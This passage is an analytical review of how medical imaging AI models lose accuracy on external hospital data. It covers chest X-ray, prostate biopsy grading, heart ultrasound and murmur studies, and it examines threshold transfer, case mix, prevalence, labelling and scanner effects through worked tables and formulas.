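Most of these summaries don't show how a model would perform if a hospital kept the supplied thresholds. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) tested this directly in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven types of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from Spain. Each network had to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and collapsed lung, and a sixth category for images with no finding.

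For each category, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on tuning images from the training collection. They then applied it unchanged to the other three collections. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really show the condition:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

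These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used network, after training on ChestX-ray14. Each figure is an average over the six categories.

| Test collection | AUC | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (internal) | 0.914 | 0.758 | 0.808 | 0.755 |
| PadChest | 0.882 | 0.321 | 0.982 | 0.175 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.664 | 0.286 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CheXpert | 0.538 | 0.332 | 0.921 | 0.275 |

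On PadChest, the AUC fell by only 0.03, which is below Yu and colleagues' threshold for a modest decrease, but F1 fell by more than half. The network still ranked the images well, but its thresholds were far too low for the scores it gave the Spanish images, so it flagged most healthy images too. On MIMIC-CXR, it flagged nearly every image. Judging by the label counts, a program that marked every image there as positive in all six categories would have an F1 of about 0.26, and the trained network reached 0.29.

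Thresholds account for only part of the fall in F1. Precision also drops when a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Collapsed lungs make up 5% of the labels in ChestX-ray14 and 0.2% in PadChest. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and the program also varied between collections. Two radiologists checked a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and disagreed with many of its labels.

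Some of the internal F1 scores look too high. ResNet50 has an internal F1 of 0.846 on CheXpert, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity, is 0.524. A model with that F1 would normally have a much larger area. The direction of the change is clear in all four collections, but its size is less certain.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of collections mattered more than the type of network, but their results leave some doubt. After training on CheXpert, ResNet50 had an AUC of 0.590 on PadChest, while the closely related ResNet101 had 0.880. They trained each network from a single random starting point, so luck could explain part of the difference, as the spread between retrained networks in WILDS suggests.

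### The PANDA challenge

Prostate pathology has an unusually well-controlled comparison from the same period as the Yu review. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, describe PANDA, a 2020 competition to grade biopsies. The organisers released 10,616 slides from Radboud University Medical Center and the Karolinska Institute, and 1,010 teams submitted algorithms. Teams could check their algorithms on 393 tuning slides but never saw the internal or external test slides. After the competition, the organisers ran 15 teams' algorithms themselves, so no developer could adjust a model to the external results.

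| | Internal | United States | Karolinska University Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 545 | 741 | 330 |
| Slides of ISUP grade 4 or 5 | 18% | 6% | 14% |
| Average QWK of the 15 algorithms | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Sensitivity for cancer, representative algorithm | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Specificity, representative algorithm | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

QWK fell by nearly the same amount in both external cohorts, but apparently for different reasons. The American slides had a narrower spread of grades, which by itself lowers QWK. If the algorithms' grades were spread like the reference grades, the published grade counts imply an average squared error of roughly 0.42 internally, 0.46 in the American cohort and 0.65 in the Swedish one. The narrower spread would then explain most of the American fall, and larger errors most of the Swedish fall.

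The American algorithms' false alarms still rose from 7 to 25 per 100 benign biopsies, which matters to patients. The rise barely affects QWK, because calling a benign slide grade 1 is an error of only one step.

Bulten and colleagues suggest that the thresholds, which the teams could set only from the tuning slides, did not suit the new laboratories. Differences in grading habits are an unlikely cause. When European and American specialists graded slides from each other's regions, the two panels' majority grades agreed closely (QWK about 0.94). However, the internal score may be slightly too high, because the organisers chose the 15 teams partly on it.

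The competition also compared the algorithms with general pathologists. On 70 Dutch internal slides, the algorithms had an average QWK of 0.876 and the pathologists 0.765. On 237 American slides, the scores were 0.828 and 0.820. The algorithms' lead shrank from 0.111 to 0.008, but a different group of pathologists read the American slides, so the change does not reflect the algorithms alone.

No later system appears to have a published score on the hidden American slides. The Karolinska protocol's tuning data apparently includes the 330 Swedish slides, so they are no longer external for that system.

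Later teams can use PANDA's public slides, but these do not provide the same test. *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* describes a model trained partly on 3,586 of the Radboud slides, so only the Karolinska slides were new to it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* (Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat, 2026) lists its accuracy as 89.4% internally and 83.1% on the Karolinska slides. Neither figure is comparable with PANDA's QWK. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* reports on a newer model for biopsies that would otherwise need an extra stain. Its AUC was 0.980 in its matched test and 0.993 and 0.951 in two fully external cohorts.

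### Heart ultrasound, heart sounds and prostate MRI

Accuracy on external data can also fall when a model estimates a quantity instead of giving a diagnosis. *AI-Enabled Accurate Non-Invasive Assessment of Pulmonary Hypertension Progression via Multi-Modal Echocardiography* (2025) presents MePH, which estimates the mean blood pressure in the lung arteries from ultrasound videos of the heart. Its average error was 5.1 mmHg on internal data and 9.2 mmHg at other hospitals in China.

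The developers attribute the difference to the ultrasound devices and the quality of the videos. But the external patients were also much sicker, with pressures centred on about 52 mmHg instead of 33. As a share of those pressures, the error rose only from about 15% to 18%. The internal figure also comes from the same data the team used to select the best-performing version of the model.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested models that detect murmurs in heart sound recordings. Nine deep networks had internal AUCs between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their external results varied widely. Two simpler models did much worse, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 internally but 0.31 and 0.32 on one external dataset. Scores that far below chance suggest that the patterns these models had learned tended to predict the opposite label in the new recordings.

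A system trained on a large and varied dataset can still perform unevenly across sites. Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports on SCARLET-1, a study of a prostate MRI system developed on 20,471 examinations from 14 countries. The system's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 in three external datasets. Among 25 sites, however, 28% had an AUC below 0.80 and 32% had one of at least 0.90. Some of that spread must be due to chance, because the sites averaged about 79 patients each. Image quality also seems to matter, since the AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones.

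### Publication bias and the problem with averages

Publication bias can make the typical gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose many models have a true AUC of 0.85 on internal data and 0.80 on external data, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. If teams publish only when the external score is above 0.80, the published external scores will average 0.824 and the gap will appear to be 0.026 instead of 0.05. If teams instead test externally only when the internal score is above 0.85, the internal scores will average 0.874 and the gap will appear to be 0.074.

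Both kinds of selection probably happen, but nobody can tell from published results alone which has the stronger effect. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation of their review. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*, a meta-analysis outside imaging, found signs of publication bias in the internal scores. Removing one small study lowered the pooled internal AUC from 0.83 to 0.78.

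Even an unbiased set of studies would not give a meaningful average fall if the internal and external scores came from different models. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a layered form of mammography, included 13 studies, only one of which reported both kinds of test. Subtracting one pooled score from the other would mostly compare different groups of models. If the externally tested models are better than average, the difference will understate how much accuracy they lost.

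Accuracy can also vary widely between external studies even when the average fall is small. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports a pooled sensitivity of 92% in studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation, but the prediction interval for a new external study runs from 32% to 99%.

The gap also depends on which hospital trained the model. In AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data*, researchers trained the same type of network on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Rhode Island Hospital, then tested both versions on both collections:

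| Training data | AUC at the NIH | AUC at Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

A team that trained only on Rhode Island images would report a fall of 0.105, while one that trained only on NIH images would report a small rise, because the Rhode Island images were easier for both networks. Comparing the two networks on the same images removes that difference in difficulty. The network trained at the other site was 0.045 worse on the NIH images and 0.036 worse on the Rhode Island images. Few studies train a second model at the external hospital, so most published gaps combine the effect of unfamiliar images with any difference in difficulty.

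The definition of an external test also varies between studies. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* cites another team that adjusted its algorithm with slides from the external hospital before testing it there. That algorithm's specificity was 90.1% internally and 97.3% externally. These figures are useful evidence about a locally adjusted model, but they cannot be averaged with results from frozen models such as those in PANDA.

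The measures are on different scales, so a fall of 0.07 means a different amount of harm in QWK, AUC and sensitivity. An error in mmHg has no equivalent on any of those scales. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a 2026 review, did not pool AUCs from different populations and validation methods for similar reasons.

The table therefore lists individual results without an average. The ultrasound and heart-sound scores in the "matched" column are internal results that may not meet the strict definition of a matched test.

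| Task and study | Measure | Matched score | External score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading prostate biopsies, Bulten and colleagues | QWK | 0.931 | 0.862 and 0.868 | Patients, laboratories, scanning sites, mix of grades |
| Detecting cribriform cancer, Szolnoky and colleagues | AUC | 0.97 | 0.90 | Patients, laboratories, scanners, most of the expert readers |
| Detecting cancer in difficult prostate biopsies, *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* | AUC | 0.980 | 0.951 and 0.993 | Patients, laboratories, scanners |
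| Chest X-ray findings, ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14, Rafferty and Rajan | AUC | 0.914 | 0.538 to 0.882 | Hospitals, equipment, labelling methods, mix of diseases |
| The same network and images | F1 | 0.758 | 0.286 to 0.332 | As above, with thresholds kept fixed |
| Pressure in the lung arteries, *AI-Enabled Accurate Non-Invasive Assessment of Pulmonary Hypertension Progression via Multi-Modal Echocardiography* | Average error (lower is better) | 5.1 mmHg | 9.2 mmHg | Hospitals, devices, video quality, severity of disease |
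| Heart murmurs, random forest, *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* | AUC | 0.690 | 0.324 | Source of the recordings |

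## Can an external cohort score higher than a matched one?

In prostate biopsies that pathologists had found hard to diagnose, one AI model had an AUC of 0.980 in its matched test in Norway and 0.993 at a French laboratory that had supplied no training data. A matched score is therefore not a strict upper bound, because a matched test removes only the errors that come from an unfamiliar laboratory and scanner. The French slides could have been easier for other reasons, and the cohorts were small enough for chance to affect the scores.

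### Biopsies that needed an extra stain

These results come from *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, by Blilie and colleagues (2025). Basal cells surround benign prostate glands but usually disappear in cancer. If a pathologist cannot tell from the H&E slide whether a gland is cancerous, the laboratory can use immunohistochemistry, which treats another section of the tissue with antibodies that make basal cells visible. This extra test costs money and delays the diagnosis.

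Blilie and colleagues tested whether AI could make some of these stains unnecessary by reading the H&E slide alone. They used a model from Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models*, and included only slides for which a pathologist had ordered the extra stain.

| | Stavanger, Norway (matched) | France (external) | Switzerland (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides (patients) | 234 (99) | 112 (49) | 164 (75) |
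| Benign slides | 129 | 66 | 65 |
| Cancers of ISUP grade 1 | 60 of 105 | 41 of 46 | 50 of 99 |
| Cancers of ISUP grade 4 or 5 | 20 of 105 | 1 of 46 | 8 of 99 |
| AUC | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.951 |
| Sensitivity, threshold 0.50 | 91.4% | 93.5% | 89.9% |
| Specificity, threshold 0.50 | 93.0% | 95.5% | 83.1% |
| Sensitivity, threshold 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity, threshold 0.01 | 80.6% | 71.2% | 52.3% |

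The Swiss pathologists gave each sampled area of the prostate one overall grade, so a single slide's grade may differ from the one counted here.

The study gives no confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals here are standard approximations based on the slide counts. The French lead in AUC is 0.013 (−0.013 to 0.039), and the Swiss shortfall is 0.029 (−0.008 to 0.066). Both intervals include zero, and they are probably too narrow because many patients supplied more than one slide. The AUCs alone therefore do not show that the model did better in France or worse in Switzerland.

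Whether the French cohort scores higher also depends on the measure. At a threshold of 0.01, which the team proposes for deciding whether to order the stain, specificity was 9 points lower in France than in Stavanger. More of the French benign slides had predicted probabilities just above 1%. These are false alarms at that threshold, but they hardly affect the AUC as long as the cancers score higher. At a threshold of 0.4, the model flagged all 46 French cancers and only 3 of the 66 benign slides. The model ranked the French slides extremely well, but 0.01 was a poor threshold for that laboratory if the aim was to save stains.

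At a threshold of 0.01, the model missed none of the 250 cancers in the three cohorts. But the team tried thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.01 on these same slides, so this is weaker evidence than the same result at a threshold fixed beforehand.

The low Swiss specificity at 0.01 is harder to attribute to chance, since the 28-point gap has an interval of roughly 14 to 42 points. The scanner probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same Philips machine digitised the French slides. Blilie and colleagues suspect that pathologists' ordering habits contributed. The Swiss pathologists had ordered the stain for only 7% of their slides, compared with 20% in Stavanger and 22% in France. If they ordered it only for the most doubtful biopsies, the Swiss cohort would be harder for both people and AI to assess.

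### Easier cases can hide a fall

A change in case mix can reverse the order of two scores even when the model is worse on every kind of case. Suppose a model detects 99% of large tumours and 80% of small ones at its home hospital, and both figures fall by 3 points at a new hospital:

| | Sensitivity, large tumours | Sensitivity, small tumours | Share of small tumours | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
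| Matched cohort | 0.99 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.895 |
| External cohort | 0.96 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.941 |

Overall sensitivity rises by 0.046 because the external cohort has so few small tumours. The change splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{ext}} - S_{\text{match}} = \sum_k v_k\,(t_k - s_k) + \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,s_k$$

Here *s*ₖ and *t*ₖ are the model's sensitivities for tumours of type *k* at the old and new hospitals, and *w*ₖ and *v*ₖ are the shares of that type in the matched and external cohorts. The left sum, which compares sensitivities for the same type of tumour, is −0.03, and the right sum, which is the effect of the case mix, is +0.076. With these sensitivities, any external cohort with fewer than about 34% small tumours would score higher than the matched one.

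Something similar may have happened in France. In Stavanger, 23 of the 105 cancers were 1 mm or shorter, compared with only one of the 41 French cancers with a recorded length. At a threshold of 0.50, the model missed nine cancers in Stavanger. Their median length was 1 mm, so at least five were 1 mm or shorter, and the model missed at most four of the 82 longer cancers, a sensitivity of at least 95%. The three cancers it missed in France were 2, 4 and 4 mm long, so its sensitivity for cancers known to be longer than 1 mm was 37 of 40, or 92.5%.

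For longer tumours, then, the model's sensitivity was higher in the matched cohort. The overall figures are therefore not evidence that the model improved in France, though too few cancers were missed to prove that it became less sensitive there.

Adjusting for tumour length alone may not make two cohorts comparable. Most of the French cancers were grade 1, which might be expected to make them harder to detect, because low-grade glands look more like benign ones. But three of the cancers missed in Stavanger were grade 4 or 5, on slides where crushed and folded tissue partly hid the tumour. A team can adjust only for features it has recorded, and few cohorts include a measure of crushed tissue.

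Selection can also make an external cohort harder. This apparently happened in the cribriform study, where a first reader had called some of the negative slides positive.

### Does prevalence change sensitivity?

In their Karolinska protocol, Mulliqi and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as "intrinsic properties of the test", unaffected by how common the disease is. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that this is true only under conditions that rarely hold. Most diseases have borderline cases, and a test makes most of its errors on those.

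Usher-Smith and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if the value is 7 or more. The test measures the value with some error, so it most often misclassifies people whose values are close to 7. When they lowered the average value, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who did had values only just above 7. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, with each varying by about 30% across the range of prevalence they tried.

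The number of borderline cases can affect accuracy even if prevalence stays the same. With 20% of people diseased, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the values followed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% when the population formed two well-separated groups. A study can create such a separation by taking its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community. A model could likewise score higher on an external cohort of obvious cancers and obviously benign biopsies than on a matched cohort of consecutive patients.

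The two positions are compatible if prevalence can rise with or without a change in the kind of cancers included. If researchers draw extra cancer slides at random from one hospital's archive, prevalence rises but the cancers are no easier or harder to detect, so sensitivity should stay the same. If prevalence is higher because a hospital sees patients at a later stage, the cancers differ too, so sensitivity may change. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point increase in prevalence.

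### Kappa and overall accuracy

Kappa changes with prevalence even if sensitivity and specificity do not. With both at 0.90, kappa is 0.80 if half the slides show cancer but only 0.59 if a tenth do, because chance agreement rises from 50% to 75.6%.

A developer whose matched cohort had 10% cancer slides would therefore report a kappa of 0.59. If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 0.85 at a new hospital where half the slides showed cancer, kappa would be 0.70. The external score would be 0.11 higher even though the model was worse at recognising both cancer and benign tissue.

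The same can happen with accuracy. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* writes it as a weighted average, where *p* is the prevalence:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + \text{specificity} \times (1 - p)$$

If sensitivity is higher than specificity, accuracy rises with prevalence. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% has an accuracy of 83% in a matched cohort where 20% of the slides show cancer. If both rates fall by 3 percentage points at an external hospital where 70% of the slides show cancer, accuracy rises to 87.5%.

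Researchers can correct for a difference in prevalence by recalculating each cohort's score at a common prevalence. Mulliqi and colleagues say they can do this for kappa and for predictive values (the chance that a positive or negative result is right) where they know how a cohort's slides were sampled. Convenience samples, such as the Aichi slides, have no well-defined population to correct to. The correction changes only the weight of cancer slides in the score. If the cancers at the new hospital are larger or more obvious, its corrected score will still be too high to compare fairly with the matched cohort's.

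### Different pathologists, different labels

A model can also score higher on an external cohort because the labels there are more accurate. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer on 95% of slides at its home hospital and 92% at a new one. One pathologist labelled the home slides and got 8% wrong, while a panel labelled the new hospital's slides and got 1% wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the labelling errors, the model agrees with the home labels on 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 87.8% of slides and with the panel's labels on 91.2%. The home score could be higher if the model had learned the home pathologist's mistakes.

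*An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, by Tolkach and colleagues (2023), shows how much the choice of labels can matter. Ten pathologists graded 227 biopsy slides from Cologne, and eleven graded 159 from Wiener Neustadt in Austria. The AI tool's average QWK with the individual pathologists was 0.77 in Cologne and 0.72 in Wiener Neustadt. With the same model and scanners, QWK rose to 0.90 and 0.86 when the team kept only slides on which at least six pathologists gave the same grade, and used that grade as the label. Part of the rise must come from dropping the ambiguous slides, about a third of the Cologne set and a quarter of the Austrian one.

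The same team excluded 75 suspicious slides from its main test of cancer detection because it could not determine whether they showed cancer. The tool had flagged 50 of them, so a study that counted such slides as benign would report more false alarms from the same tool.

The comparison between Stavanger and France depends just as much on a few labels. Two pathologists reviewed the nine Stavanger cancers that the model had missed, this time with the extra stain beside the H&E slide. They would not have made a definite diagnosis of cancer in four of them. Without those four slides, sensitivity in Stavanger rises from 91.4% to 95.0%, above the French figure of 93.5%.

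That new figure is not a fair replacement for the old one, because the pathologists reviewed only slides on which the model had disagreed with the label. Some of the 96 cancers the model got right may have been equally doubtful. The pathologists also had no digitised copies of the extra stains from France. The protocol by Mulliqi and colleagues has a similar weakness in one additional analysis, in which experts reread slides with serious AI errors. The experts do not see the original diagnosis or the model's answer, but rereading only the model's errors can usually only improve its score.

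### One pathologist for every site

A better remedy is to have the same person grade slides from every site, whether or not the model got them right. The protocol's lead pathologist regraded 543 slides from nine cohorts, 132 from Stavanger and Radboud and 411 from seven external cohorts. This allows three comparisons at each site: the model's grades with the local grades, the model's grades with the lead pathologist's, and the local grades with the lead pathologist's.

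Suppose the model's QWK in the matched test is 0.90 against both the local grades and the lead pathologist's. At an external hospital, it is 0.80 against local grades and 0.87 against the lead pathologist's grades for the same slides. About 0.07 of the 0.10 fall then comes from the change of reader, which leaves 0.03 for differences in the laboratory, the scanner and the patients. If the external score were higher than the matched one with local grades but lower with the lead pathologist's, the apparent improvement would have come from the labels.

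Regrading also puts the labels on the same scale. Some hospitals recorded a grade for each slide, while others recorded one for each sampled area of the prostate or for the whole patient. The lead pathologist graded individual slides, so the team took the highest slide grade within each area or patient to compare with those hospitals' original grades.

Each cohort has only 41 to 72 slides. If a model classified 85% of 66 slides correctly, the 95% interval would extend about 9 points in each direction, so regrading can detect a large reader effect at one hospital but not a difference of 2 or 3 points. The reader who regraded the slides may also make the same errors at every site, and had graded most of the model's training slides. Regrading makes the sites' scores comparable, which is necessary for measuring the generalisation gap, but it does not make the absolute scores more accurate.

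When no single pathologist reads slides from every site, differences between pathologists can be impossible to separate from differences between sites. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their protocol for older Swedish biopsies, where different pathologists annotated overlapping sets of slides.

### Adjusting the model to the new hospital first

One of the clearest cases of a higher external score comes from a 2020 study by Pantanowitz and colleagues. Health Exec's *Prostate algorithm may be ready for routine clinical practice* reports that Ibex Medical Analytics developed the algorithm and sponsored the study, which researchers at UPMC in Pittsburgh led. Tolkach and colleagues give these results:

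| | Slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 2,501 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| External | 355 | 98.5% | 97.3% |

False alarms fell from about 10 to 3 per 100 benign slides. But before the external test, the team had calibrated the algorithm to the external hospital's staining, scanning and tissue quality, using other slides from there. Tolkach and colleagues object that the study therefore cannot show how well the algorithm generalises to new data. The test slides were new, so this is not leakage in the usual sense, but the test did not measure performance at an unfamiliar hospital.

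A higher threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more cancers, would also produce this change in sensitivity and specificity. If the scores of cancer and benign slides follow normal curves of equal width, raising the threshold on the internal slides until specificity reached 97.3% would leave a sensitivity of about 98%. That is close to the external result, so the algorithm may not have separated cancer from benign tissue any better at the new hospital.

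*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* lists the internal figures the other way round, with a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 99.6%. If those figures are correct, sensitivity was the rate that improved externally. Either way, one rate was higher at the external hospital and the other was lower.

Testing a model after local adjustment is useful to a hospital that will receive the same adjustment, with the same number of slides and staff effort. Scoring the model on the same external slides before and after the adjustment would be more informative, because it would show how much accuracy the model lost in moving to a new hospital and how much of that loss the adjustment recovered.

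Even without adjustment, a tool can be as accurate at an external hospital as at one that supplied training data, or more accurate. Tolkach and colleagues set their tool's thresholds on part of the training data and froze them before testing. The tool detected every cancer slide in the cohorts from Aachen and Brunswick, which had supplied no training data, but not every one in the cohort from Cologne, which had supplied 190 biopsy cores. Cologne is only loosely comparable to a matched cohort, since those cores were a very small part of the training set.

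### When is the matched score an upper bound?

The formula for case mix also gives the conditions for a true bound. If the two cohorts have the same mix, the sum on the right is zero. If the model is no better at the new hospital on any type of case, the sum on the left cannot be positive, so the external score cannot be higher. In practice this requires all of the following:

- The model and its threshold are the same in both tests, and nobody has adjusted either to the new hospital.
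- Both cohorts have the same proportions of easy and hard cases, or the researchers have reweighted the results to make them so. For kappa, accuracy and predictive values, prevalence must match as well.
- The labels are equally reliable and follow the same definitions.
- No type of case is easier for the model at the new hospital, for example because the images are sharper or the tissue better preserved.
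- Both cohorts are large enough that chance cannot reverse the order.

Sensitivity alone often fails the requirement that no type of case becomes easier, because it rises whenever scores shift upwards past a fixed threshold, as they apparently did for the cribriform model at Aichi. The matched score is therefore a more plausible upper bound on the external score when both are measured by AUC, or by sensitivity at a fixed specificity, than when they are measured by sensitivity or specificity alone.

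Researchers can check most of these conditions from records or by regrading slides. But the only direct way to find out whether the new hospital's images are easier for the model is to test the model on them, which gives the hospital its own external score and makes the bound unnecessary.

Without that test, the matched score is best treated as usually, but not always, higher than the external one. Training fits a model to its home laboratory and scanner, so changing either is more likely to lower its accuracy than to raise it. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) describes a fall on external cohorts as frequent. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 81% of radiology algorithms scored lower on external data, while roughly one in five did not.

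Chance alone would produce some of those exceptions. With cohorts the size of those from Stavanger and Switzerland, the difference between two AUCs has a standard error of about 0.019. A model whose true AUC was 0.02 lower at the new hospital would still score higher there in about one comparison in seven.

For the same reasons, an external score can be too optimistic. Testing on external cohorts avoids only the optimistic bias that comes from sharing a laboratory and scanner with the training data, so Mulliqi and colleagues go too far when they write that it "avoids any optimistic bias". If an external cohort has few small tumours, the model will score higher on it than it would at a hospital with many.

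## How much of the fall is due to the scanner alone?

The scanner accounted for about a third of the fall in accuracy on one set of prostate biopsies from outside the training data, and none of the fall on a second such set. Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues measured this by rescanning the glass slides on the scanner that had supplied their training images. Rescanning keeps the patients, tissue, stain and pathologist's diagnosis the same, so any change in the model's output must come from the scanning.

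Let *s*₀ be the score on familiar data, *s*_new the score on the outside slides as first scanned, and *s*_re the score on the same slides after rescanning on the training scanner. The fall then splits into two parts:

$$s_0 - s_{\text{new}} = (s_0 - s_{\text{re}}) + (s_{\text{re}} - s_{\text{new}})$$

The last bracket is the scanner's share. The bracket before it contains everything else, including the laboratory, the patients and the labels. The model had an AUC of 0.98 in cross-validation on its development slides, and these AUCs on the outside slides:

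| Test set | Original scan | Rescan on the training scanner | Original scan, restyled by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (85 slides) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Second (50 slides) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

After rescanning, the second set regained 0.05 of the 0.15 fall in AUC, while the AUC in the first set was slightly lower. Specificity at the threshold that detects every cancer followed the same pattern, rising from 33% to 53% in the second set and falling from 64% to 42% in the first.

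These sets are too small to show how much of the fall is due to the scanner. Judging by the published accuracies, about 18 of the 50 slides in the second set showed cancer. If a rescan moved one cancer slide from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUC would rise by 1/18, or 0.056, which equals the whole improvement.

The last column of the table suggests where the rest of the loss came from. The team used a neural network to redraw the original scans in the style of the development slides, changing both colour and sharpness. This brought the AUC almost back to 0.98 with the same patients and labels, so most of the fall probably came from how the images looked. Rescanning can correct only the differences in appearance caused by the scanner, not those caused by the stain.

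### Changing the laboratory or the scanner

In *Algorithm-assisted diagnosis of Hirschsprung's disease*, Greenberg, Samueli and colleagues (2024) varied the laboratory and the scanner separately. In Hirschsprung's disease, part of the bowel lacks ganglion cells, a type of nerve cell. The algorithm searches a patient's slides for possible ganglion cells and shows a pathologist the best candidates in sets of three images. The researchers counted an error when the algorithm and the pathologist clearly disagreed about a set.

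The algorithm's original training slides all came from a Tel Aviv hospital with a Philips scanner.

| Laboratory | Scanner | Image sets | Ganglion cells missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv | Philips | 667 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Be'er Sheva | Philips | 675 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Haifa | Philips | 417 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| Afula | Philips | 465 | 5.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
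| Tel Aviv | Hamamatsu | 348 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Tel Aviv | 3DHISTECH | 447 | 0.9% | 8.9% | 9.8% |

The error rate rose with all three new laboratories but with only one of the two new scanners, the 3DHISTECH. That scanner raised it about as much as the worst laboratory did, so the scanner effect depends heavily on which scanner is used. The 3DHISTECH images also differed more from the Philips images in colour distribution than the Hamamatsu images did.

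At the new laboratories the algorithm mostly missed ganglion cells, often because the stain was faint or the image out of focus, whereas on the 3DHISTECH scanner it mostly raised false alarms. The team could find no cause for 23 of the 40 false alarms. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that training on more laboratories would reduce misses and training on more scanners would reduce false alarms. The suggestion about scanners is based on only one machine, since the Hamamatsu scanner produced more misses than false alarms.

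The comparison probably understates the effect of the laboratory, because the team had fine-tuned the algorithm on two cases from each new hospital but none from the new scanners. It is also only partly a rescan experiment, because the two extra scanners digitised subsets of the Tel Aviv cases and the algorithm selected candidates separately from each scan, so the image sets did not always show the same cells. No slides came from both a new laboratory and a new scanner.

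### The two rescanned sets at Karolinska

The Karolinska protocol has much larger rescanned sets, and one of them does combine a new laboratory with a new scanner:

| Slides | Laboratory | Scanners also used for training data | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 287 from Stockholm | Supplied training data | Aperio, Philips and two Hamamatsu models | Grundium |
| 503 from Lodz | New | Philips | Grundium |

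The Stockholm set gives ten pairs of scanners. Six pairs compare two scanners used in training, and their agreement should be high because Mulliqi and colleagues also train the model on repeated scans. Only the four pairs that include the Grundium test a scanner that is new to the model.

In the Lodz set, the Philips scans are partly external and the Grundium scans fully external, but both show the same tissue. The difference in accuracy between them would show how much of the fall at Lodz is due to the scanner. The planned analysis measures only whether the model gives the same answer on both scans, using weighted kappas and the percentage of slides on which the answer changes. The slides already have grades agreed by two pathologists, so the team could easily score each set of scans against those grades.

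In both comparisons, some of the apparent scanner effect could be due to the age of the slides, because stains fade. The Philips scans at Lodz date from the winter of 2019–2020 and the Grundium scans from early 2023. In the Stockholm cohort, scanning on one of the Hamamatsu machines began in 2014, while the Grundium scans date from 2023.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Two scans can get the same answer from a model and both answers can be wrong. Suppose three models each read 100 slides on scanners A and B:

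| | Right on both | Right only on A | Right only on B | Wrong on both | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Model 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Model 3 gives every patient the same answer on both scanners, but it is the least accurate of the three. Models 1 and 2 are equally consistent across scanners, but only Model 2 is less accurate on scanner B. Model 1's overall accuracy doesn't fall because its errors cancel out, although ten patients would get a different answer on the other scanner.

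For yes-or-no answers, accuracy on two scanners cannot differ by more than the share of slides whose answer changes between them. In the cribriform study, the answer changed on at most about three of the 71 rescanned slides between any two scanners, so changing the scanner cannot have lowered accuracy on those slides by more than about 4 percentage points.

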